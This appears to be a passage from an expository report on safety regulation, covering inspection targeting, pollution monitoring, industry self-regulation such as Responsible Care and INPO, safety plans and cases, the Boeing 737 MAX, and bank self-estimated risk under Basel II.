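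According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections, so officials could not choose which of these plants got them. The other 479 were the comparison group. Each of the 481 plants was due one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

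Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the extra visits than on the visits officials had chosen themselves. If a regulator saves its costly punishments for the worst cases, a visit to a plant slightly over the limit may change little.

Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of taking away officials' choice. They estimate that half the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

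The threefold difference depends on the model, since the experiment did not directly compare the two ways of choosing plants. The experiment provides more direct evidence of the small response to the extra visits. That result is somewhat surprising, because officials who choose freely which plants to inspect can spare their friends or take bribes. In Gujarat, their knowledge of the plants evidently outweighed any favouritism.

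That knowledge was still poor. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, and evidence from China supports them. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of the introduction of air-pollution monitors there, found that the monitors led officials to increase enforcement against local firms and target it better, and that overall pollution fell.

The Indian and American results are compatible because the two lotteries drew from different pools. OSHA's included only workplaces with high injury rates, so even a random visit usually reached a dangerous place, while the Indian lottery covered every plant in the treatment group. In both countries, better information about individual workplaces would have made each visit more useful.

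### False reports

Johnson and colleagues tested whether firms under-reported injuries to avoid inspection. They checked whether an unusual number of workplaces had reported injury rates just below OSHA's cutoffs, and found no such cluster.

OSHA had made this kind of cheating difficult. The cutoffs applied to injuries from two years earlier, so a firm could not know what figure it had to stay under. OSHA also audited a random sample of the surveyed workplaces and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. Each year, it also added to its lists some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low rates, to check their figures.

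The test would miss a firm that leaves out half its injuries, because that firm would end up far below the cutoff rather than just under it. OSHA's audits found little misreporting, but they compared the survey answers with the firm's own injury log, so they could miss injuries that a worker never mentioned or a manager never wrote down.

Adam Finkel, who directed OSHA's health standards programmes from 1995 to 2000, wrote in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that relying on injury rates leads inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", or firms that fully comply with the rules. He added that this approach also misses firms with inaccurate records and firms whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. This last group matters especially for disease. Finkel cites about 4,500 deaths a year from workplace accidents and an estimated 40,000 from long-term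 exposure to toxic substances, but deaths from exposure rarely show up in injury rates.

Finkel's remedy is to use warning signs that firms do not report themselves. He and his colleagues combined OSHA's inspection results with EPA's records. Judged by the penalties OSHA imposed, conditions were more than five times as severe at sites that had broken EPA's rules most or all of the time as at sites EPA had never inspected.

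Part of that difference may reflect the type of industry, since EPA has little reason to inspect a warehouse. But in a fairer comparison, OSHA also imposed higher penalties at frequent violators than at sites that EPA had inspected and found compliant. A firm trying to evade this kind of targeting would have to deceive both agencies.

### Clean air on inspection days

Firms and local governments also sometimes behave well only when someone is measuring. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) found evidence of this in American air quality. The EPA uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. Many of these monitors sample the air only once every six days, which saves money, and the EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

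Zou used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five days in six when monitors were off. Around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had exceeded the level of the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had been clean.

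Deliberate behaviour is the most plausible explanation, since no natural cause of pollution follows a six-day calendar. It would also explain why Zou found no gap around monitors that sampled every day or measured pollutants without a legal limit. Where EPA retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored, which closed the gap.

Local governments probably played a part. EPA penalizes whole counties, and local agencies know how close their county is to the limit, while a single factory seldom does. These agencies can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 percent more likely to do so on a monitored day, though Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

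EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates, the obvious remedy, cost more to administer. Random dates also might not help much, since local agencies do much of the monitoring and would need to know when to take the samples. More frequent monitoring looks more promising. At sites that sampled every three days, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at the sites far from any daily monitor.

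Sampling every day would remove the opportunity. Daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every six days, so upgrading about 600 sites would have cost about $12 million a year. But someone must also make sure that the monitors stay on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) designed a test to detect monitors that shut down on days when the local government expects bad air.

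Workplace inspections are harder to game in this way because OSHA's inspectors arrive unannounced, which leaves a plant no time to fit missing machine guards.

### How much to leave to chance

A regulator should send most inspectors where it expects them to prevent the most harm, but choose some visits at random. Random visits can catch firms that report false figures, and they also show whether the targeting works. If inspectors went only to plants that a model had flagged, the regulator would never learn about the dangerous plants it had missed, and it would have no comparison group for measuring the effect of its visits. Johnson and colleagues could compare targeting rules only because OSHA had left part of the choice to a lottery.

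OSHA could collect this information and still prevent almost as many injuries. Suppose it has 1,000 visits to make. Visits chosen by the best rule prevent 5 injuries each, and random visits to workplaces on the list prevent 2.4 each. If OSHA chooses 100 of the visits at random and the rest by the rule, the total falls from 5,000 injuries prevented to 4,740, or by about 5 percent. Even if the random visits prevented no injuries, the total would fall by only 10 percent.

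None of these studies shows what the best share is. It should probably be larger where firms supply the data themselves or where a regulator knows little about a new industry. A regulator could also weight the lottery so that plants with worse records are more likely to be visited but every plant has some chance.

A regulator must also decide how much to reveal about how it selects firms for inspection. Firms can understand and challenge a simple rule based on past injuries more easily than a machine-learning score, but they can also learn how to avoid being selected. Averaging injuries over four years also makes avoidance harder, because a firm would have to falsify its records for years.

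OSHA's current programme uses only 2023 data to judge whether a workplace's injury rate is high, and uses the two earlier years only to spot rising rates, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA revises Site-Specific Targeting program*. The National Law Review reports that the programme will run for two years unless OSHA replaces it, so inspectors may still be visiting a plant in early 2027 because of one bad year in 2023. OSHA already has the figures for all three years, and averaging them would be an easy improvement.

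## Do industries keep safety rules that nobody outside enforces?

Members of the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Members may have had fewer serious accidents, but the evidence is weaker. American nuclear operators set up a tougher scheme that seems to have worked better, but a government regulator and an insurer backed it.

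### Why an industry might police itself

Inspectors rarely visit most plants and often do not know which are the most dangerous. A plant's own engineers know its hazards better and can change a procedure in days. Companies can also agree on a standard sooner than a government can impose one, as carmakers did with automatic brakes.

Firms in an industry also share a reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told one company from another. Careful companies therefore had a reason to make careless ones improve.

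But each company also has a reason to let the others do the work. Take the earlier example of a precaution that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, at a firm that would itself lose $100 million. Suppose the industry has 51 such firms, and a disaster at one costs each of the others $10 million in lost trust. If all of them take the precaution, each gains

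0.5% × $100 million + 50 × 0.5% × $10 million = $3 million,

which is more than it spends. A firm that secretly skips the precaution while the others take it saves $2 million and loses only $0.5 million. The agreement will hold only if cheating costs a firm at least $1.5 million in some other way, and if someone can tell who is cheating.

Many economists expect industry codes without penalties to fail, because careless firms may join to hide among careful ones and members may do less than they promised. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because a shared code makes companies look alike to outsiders. Defenders of self-regulation reply that informal pressure can replace penalties. Chief executives do not like to look bad in front of their peers, companies may come to accept new standards as normal, and members can teach one another techniques that save money. Competition law often limits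 the penalties that rival companies can impose on one another, so an association may have to rely on informal pressure alone.

### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, relied on this kind of pressure, an approach that a board member of the trade association called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company's chief executive had to sign an annual self-assessment, and leading companies could press laggards at regular meetings.

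The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It required companies to reduce their waste continually but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a programme to use less office paper could have met this requirement.

They compared members with non-members using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register where American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. The data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

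Some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others, so the researchers weighted emissions by toxicity. They based the weights on the smallest spill that a company must report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

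Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That second result depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention away from members and towards non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

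In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account more fully for companies choosing whether to join. They used instrumental variables, including conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, even though nobody in Louisiana pressured it.

The draft version covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership was associated with about 20 percent more toxic air pollution per employee before correcting for which companies joined, and 3 to 5 percent more afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore came from dirtier companies joining. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so a large benefit is unlikely. Some versions of the analysis showed a statistically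 significant rise of 7 to 9 percent, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress.

The final version, published in 2013 with 3,278 plants, estimates a 15.9 percent rise in pollution. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, or even to be sure that membership made pollution worse, but neither version finds a reduction.

The method assumes that a company does not spread cleaner technology from one plant to another. That may be wrong, since workplace inspections at one site also reduced injuries at the company's other sites. If Dow, for example, responded to pressure in New Jersey by cleaning up its Louisiana plant as well, the study would wrongly credit Responsible Care with the improvement. That error would make the programme look better than it was, so it cannot explain why the study found no benefit.

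### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study, covers 304 accidents that each killed at least one worker or put three or more in hospital. Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but they were also larger and more hazardous. The researchers therefore tried to estimate how many accidents member plants would have had outside the programme.

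Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of pollutants it had to control under the Clean Air Act. A company with a high share had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care and following its pollution code added little to its costs. The researchers assumed that this share did not affect accidents directly, because equipment that filters a chimney's output should not stop a vessel from exploding.

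The size of the effect is open to doubt. The effect is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. It also implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. For a narrower group of accidents, such as explosions and those involving violations related to the code, the model implies a rate of 6.70 without the programme. The two figures cannot both be right, because the wider count includes these accidents.

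A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of roughly 30 percent compared with members' actual rate. This lower estimate is more believable, but matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how seriously managers already took safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year even on this estimate.

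### Did outside certification help?

Until the mid-2000s, members could largely assess themselves. In 1992, a campaign group tested their openness by calling 192 member plants and asking nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the code required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

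From 2005, the association required every member to have an outside body certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at member and non-member plants when this requirement began. They found no statistically significant effect.

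Certification may still have had an effect, because serious accidents are rare and changes in their number are hard to detect. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a 2014 draft with a somewhat different sample, covered only 150 accidents over 16 years. Its main estimate of certification's effect was 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error from about 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Member plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so certification could have cut accidents by half without the study detecting it.

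Emissions are easier to study because every plant reports them every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions either.

| Study | Years | Plants | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Membership and toxic emissions | Members improved more slowly, but not significantly so in the stricter test |
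| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, final version | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Membership and toxic emissions | 15.9 percent more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Membership and serious accidents | 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Certification and accidents | No significant effect |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Certification and toxic emissions | No significant effect |

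The 2014 draft also found that plants had fewer accidents after OSHA inspected or fined them. This is a weak comparison between government enforcement and self-regulation, because serious accidents prompt inspections and a plant's record tends to improve after a bad year anyway.

### Does self-interest explain the difference?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that members reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents cost them money. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Companies could legally release many of the chemicals in the emissions register, so releasing less of them earned a company little. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper, since it may need only closer attention from managers, while cutting pollution often requires new equipment.

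The researchers argue that a voluntary code can help even when preventing accidents already saves companies money, because senior managers overlook worthwhile precautions, and signing a safety report and facing their peers makes them notice. If they are right, a code can get a firm to take a precaution that would pay for itself. It can do little to get a firm to spend $2 million on a precaution worth only $0.5 million to the firm, which is the kind of case that justifies regulation.

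If this is right, outside certification should matter most for pollution, where members have the most to gain from breaking their promises. Li and colleagues made this argument in their 2014 draft, citing an early version of the emissions study that found pollution fell after certification. The final version found no fall, so the study no longer supports the argument. However, the certificates covered management systems, and a company can have a well-documented system and still pollute just as much.

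The effect on accidents may not have lasted, either. Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership itself on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up. OSHA's 1992 process safety rule applied to plants whether or not their owners belonged to the association. Responsible Care may therefore have led members to take some precautions a few years before the law required them of everyone.

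The self-interest explanation is plausible and fits the general theory, but of the two parts of the pattern it explains, only the lack of a benefit for pollution is well established.

Responsible Care may have achieved its aim of protecting the industry's reputation even without making plants cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once Responsible Care existed. Fading memories of Bhopal could have contributed to the decline. But if the code did protect members' reputations, it also gave them less reason to make it stricter. King and Lenox observe that a chemical association can help its members by changing public opinion, whereas a fishing community that overfishes runs out of fish whatever the public thinks.

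### Promises that firms keep when someone is watching

Some firms follow through on a promise to police themselves. The EPA reduces fines for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when such commitments led to better compliance.

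Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation is of limited use for reforming the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's wish to do the right thing but cannot replace enforcement.

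Surveillance helped, while explicit threats did not. Threats may displace better motives, as some research on environmental enforcement suggests. But regulators threaten firms that are already in trouble, so a selection effect could produce the same pattern even if threats did no harm. Selection is less of a concern for the surveillance result, because regulators tend to watch bad plants more closely, which should have made surveillance look less effective than it was.

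This is a problem for regulators who reward volunteers with less scrutiny. Plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and regulators then scrutinized them less. OSHA likewise takes members of its Voluntary Protection Programs off its list for planned inspections. This frees inspectors to visit other plants, but volunteers may be less likely to keep their commitments when regulators scrutinize them less.

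### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document, INPO's members gave it ample authority to press individual companies for change.

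INPO goes much further than Responsible Care did. It sends teams, including experts from other operators, to inspect a plant and judge how well it is run. Operators help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. It grades each plant and keeps the report confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be frank. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO can take an unresolved problem to the company's board, and its pressure can get executives replaced or a plant shut down. A plant's grade also affects its insurance.

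Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. By contrast, some companies reportedly resigned from the chemical association when it pressed them. A nuclear operator that resigned from INPO would probably have had to explain its decision to its insurer and to the NRC.

The industry's performance improved. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the three years to 2010, they produced more than 90 percent of what they could have generated at full power. Unplanned shutdowns and broken equipment are bad for both safety and output, though a reactor that runs reliably is not necessarily safe.

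Nobody can measure how much of this is due to INPO, because every American nuclear operator joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and the electricity industry changed in other ways. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the power companies' own teams most of the credit. Joseph Rees, the scholar who wrote the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but he based this on a case study.

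The improvement was also profitable. A reactor that runs 90 percent of the time instead of 60 percent generates 50 percent more electricity with the same expensive equipment. INPO therefore also fits the self-interest explanation, since much of what it demanded was worth doing for the money alone.

People who know the institute disagree about what makes it effective. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and the severe but private reviews, not federal authority or costly penalties. Rees thought the NRC played an important role and called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Two cases in about twenty years mean that INPO relied on peer pressure almost all the time, but every operator would have known that INPO could go to the NRC if it ignored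 that pressure.

Operators also had reason to fear new rules. In the early 1980s, the NRC was considering stricter regulation of how power companies organised and managed their plants, according to the National Academies. The NRC and INPO have since worked together on official documents, including *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's account of its nuclear safety under an international treaty. INPO wrote its own standards, but outsiders could always punish the industry.

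### How many industries are like nuclear power?

Nuclear operators had an unusual combination of advantages. There were few of them, so each could know how the others were doing. For most of INPO's early history they were regulated monopolies that did not compete for customers, which made it easier to share information and spend money on safety. Each also knew that a second serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against every reactor.

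Chemical companies shared a reputation, but there were about 1,500 of them, many of them direct competitors, and their association could not take a bad report to a regulator that was ready to close the plant. The carmakers that promised automatic brakes also competed, but there were only 20 of them and an outside body published their progress. AI developers have also made pledges, and the leading ones are few but compete hard.

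The oil industry considered the nuclear model after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and caused a vast oil spill. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the official inquiry noted that INPO had served the nuclear industry's self-interest, and saw the same interest in oil, where the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. Both industries also need the government's permission to operate, and neither industry's regulator could match the companies' technical expertise.

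But the inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, also saw obstacles to copying INPO. American nuclear plants had 26 owners and stood on 66 fixed sites. Offshore drilling has many more companies, which compete for the same oil fields and guard their technology. Several of them may also work on one well, as on the Deepwater Horizon, where BP was in charge of the well and Transocean owned the rig. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission called for the industry to transform its own safety culture alongside more effective government oversight, not in place of it.

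The rig also showed the limits of relying on firms' knowledge of their own hazards. In a survey cited by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, conducted weeks before the explosion, about 46 percent of the Transocean crew members surveyed felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Outside reviewers might have heard about those situations in confidence, but only if someone had the power to send them aboard.

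## Does it work when the law lets firms write their own safety plans?

A law can make firms use what they know about their own hazards by requiring each firm to write a safety plan and punishing firms that break their plans. Such laws seem to have reduced toxic chemical releases in the United States, but nobody has shown that they prevent disasters. When banking rules let large banks estimate their own risks, the banks understated them.

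California now applies this approach, management-based regulation, to AI by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What the firm has to do

American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat and poultry plants to write plans for preventing contamination. Coglianese and Lazer describe the system in *Management-Based Regulation*. A plant that sells cooked chicken would take these steps:

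1. It draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. For example, bacteria might survive the cooking.
2. It writes a plan that sets a limit wherever it can control a hazard, such as a minimum temperature for the cooked meat. The plan also says how often staff will check the limit and what they will do with a batch that fails.
3. Staff keep records of their measurements and corrections.
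4. Managers review whether the plan is working and revise it if necessary.
5. Government inspectors read the plan and the records, and watch the work. The plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

OSHA's process safety rule for chemical plants follows the same pattern, but these laws differ in how much they demand. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States checks them later. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan how to use less of them, but not to carry out the plan.

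### When does this approach suit an industry?

Coglianese and Lazer compare management-based regulation, in which firms write their own plans, with the two main alternatives. A performance standard works well if the regulator can measure the result cheaply. A prescriptive standard works well if firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, because the same precaution suits them all. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

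In food safety, for example, laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Firms also differ greatly. The FDA noted that even among juice producers, no two have the same combination of ingredient source, technique and facilities. Chemical safety is even harder to regulate, because no test can measure whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 sites.

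Unfortunately, the same conditions make these laws hard to enforce. A regulator that cannot name the right precaution or measure the result will also find it hard to judge a firm's plan.

Firms also differ in their ability to plan. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* reports that large pipeline companies liked the flexibility, while many small gas utilities wanted the government to tell them what to do. It also cites a study in which some small firms avoided the chemical-accident rules by moving chemicals off site to stay below the legal threshold. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage.

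### Why a firm might plan badly

A firm may gain from planning, from carrying out the plan, from both or from neither. Coglianese and Lazer work out what the law must enforce in each case:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Will carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

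They think the last case is probably the most common. The third is more complicated than it seems, because requiring firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from planning. Suppose planning costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the firm would plan even without a law.

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a danger to the public, which the regulator would force the firm to correct at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected result becomes

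10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million − $50,000 = −$150,000.

The firm stops planning, so nobody discovers either improvement. If the firm planned honestly, an expected fine of more than $150,000 for not planning would make it start again. But it could write a plan that leaves out the $2 million problem. The law relies on firms to find hazards that inspectors would miss, and those are also the easiest hazards to hide.

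### Do planning laws reduce pollution and accidents?

The best evidence comes from 14 American states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those that had to write plans with those that did not. Toxic releases fell more at factories covered by the laws. These factories were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent instead of filtering its fumes.

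The states chose to adopt these laws, so they may have differed from other states in ways that also affected emissions. Massachusetts credits its law with part of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average. Bennear's comparison is more reliable than a single state's record, though it does not fully account for such differences.

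Her measure is also limited because it counts total pounds of chemicals, not their toxicity, and relies on plants to report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

Still, the result is better than that of Responsible Care, the voluntary code of management practices, whose members did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies. The studies of the laws and of the code used different methods and samples of plants, but the contrast suggests that a legal duty to plan achieves more than a promise to plan.

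A law that requires firms to write plans can work even if it doesn't require them to carry the plans out. In a Massachusetts survey, about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. Presumably many of these projects saved money, and the plants had never looked for them before.

The effect may not last. The National Academies, citing Bennear and other researchers, warn that planning can become a paperwork exercise at some firms. A first plan may reveal a leaking valve or a wasteful process that is easy to fix, but the problems left for later plans are harder to find and more expensive to correct. Some people in the offshore oil industry call the result "pencil-whipping", meaning thorough documents that have little to do with the actual work.

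The evidence on accidents is much weaker. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA issued its process safety rule only in 1992, and EPA issued its version in 1996, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the decline they caused.

### Safety cases for offshore oil

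In 1988, the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the British part of the North Sea and killed 167 people. The official inquiry recommended that Britain replace its detailed technical rules with a system like Norway's, in which operators had to show how they would control their own risks.

British installations now need a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies what could cause a major accident and argues that its precautions are sufficient. The safety case must show that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means that further precautions would cost far more than they are worth. The Transportation Research Board (TRB) reports that most safety cases are several hundred pages long. The operator needs the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to accept the document, and HSE's specialists often ask for more evidence first. An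 operator that does not do what it promised in its safety case breaks the law.

Britain also kept some specific requirements. For example, HSE's guidance says that an installation should normally have survival craft with room for 150 percent of the people on board.

In 2006, the American offshore regulator suggested making safety management compulsory. It had reviewed accidents and inspection records and concluded that its technical rules did not ensure that operators and contractors communicated well or analysed the hazards of each job. But the industry's own safety management code was still voluntary when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Six months later, the government issued a rule that made safety management compulsory and drew on that code.

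The new rule initially let companies audit themselves. The regulator found that companies were more interested in documenting their programmes than in applying them, and tended to adopt standard programmes that did not fit their operations. It then required outside audits, which raises the separate question of whether those auditors are independent.

In the mid-2010s, the two countries still enforced their rules very differently, according to TRB:

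| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | About 320 | More than 2,000 |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in the offshore division | About 120 inspectors and 130 engineers |
| Inspections in a year | 135 planned (2015) | More than 20,000 (2016) |
| Typical inspection | Two or three days, by a team of specialists | A few hours, using a checklist |
| First check of the safety plan | HSE, before operation | Outside auditors, within two years |

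The American regulator made more than 160 visits per inspector. A checklist visit can show whether an alarm works, but it leaves little time to ask whether the company understands its main dangers. HSE planned to visit only about a third of its installations in 2015. It relies on long discussions with operators and unions, which American open-government rules would make harder.

Accident figures do not show which system is safer. Britain averaged about 0.7 offshore deaths a year between 2007 and 2015, while the United States averaged nearly 4 between 2009 and 2016. But only the American figure includes helicopter crashes, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster accounts for about a third of the American deaths. Averages over such short periods are also a poor guide to the risk of disasters. At 0.7 deaths a year, it would take about 240 years to reach the death toll of Piper Alpha.

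Researchers also cannot easily measure what the American rule changed. It applied to all operators, so there was no control group, and some drilling companies already had similar programmes because they worked in Britain or Norway too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator gives up more control when it also lets a firm's employees judge whether the firm has complied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft, but it has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf because it does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, a new version of the company's best-selling airliner.

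Boeing had added software that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated the software on two planes, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a 2020 report, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency had delegated too much. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

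The FAA had the power to reject the design, but it did not understand what it was approving. It relied on employees of a company that was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Delegation alone is not a full explanation, because the FAA also delegated during decades when airline accidents became much rarer. Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose more about systems that affect safety, and the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

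### Banks that estimated their own risks

Researchers were able to measure one failure in banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses when borrowers default. The rules used to sort loans into broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. In 2007, an international standard called Basel II let banks calculate the requirement with their own models. If a model gave a borrower a higher chance of default, the bank needed more capital for that loan. Supervisors had to approve every model, and many banks had more than 100 of them.

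Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved the models. A company could therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

Banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected the capital requirement. If a bank whose requirement didn't depend on the estimate put the chance at 1 percent, a bank whose requirement did would typically have reported between 0.71 and 0.78 percent. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The researchers calculate that if the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion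 more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

The banks probably knew these loans were riskier than they reported, since they charged at least as much interest on them as on comparable loans under the old rules. They also understated risk most when they had the most to gain, for example when they were short of capital.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly, which suggests that bankers did not simply type in lower numbers. The underestimation was worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For instance, a loan officer with doubts about a borrower may have had less reason to record them where they would affect the model's estimate.

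The reform also favoured the largest banks, since only they could afford the complex models. They increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the simpler rules. The new system may have had benefits that the study did not measure, such as directing credit to better borrowers, but it left the banks that used it less able to absorb losses.

### Can regulators tell a good plan from a bad one?

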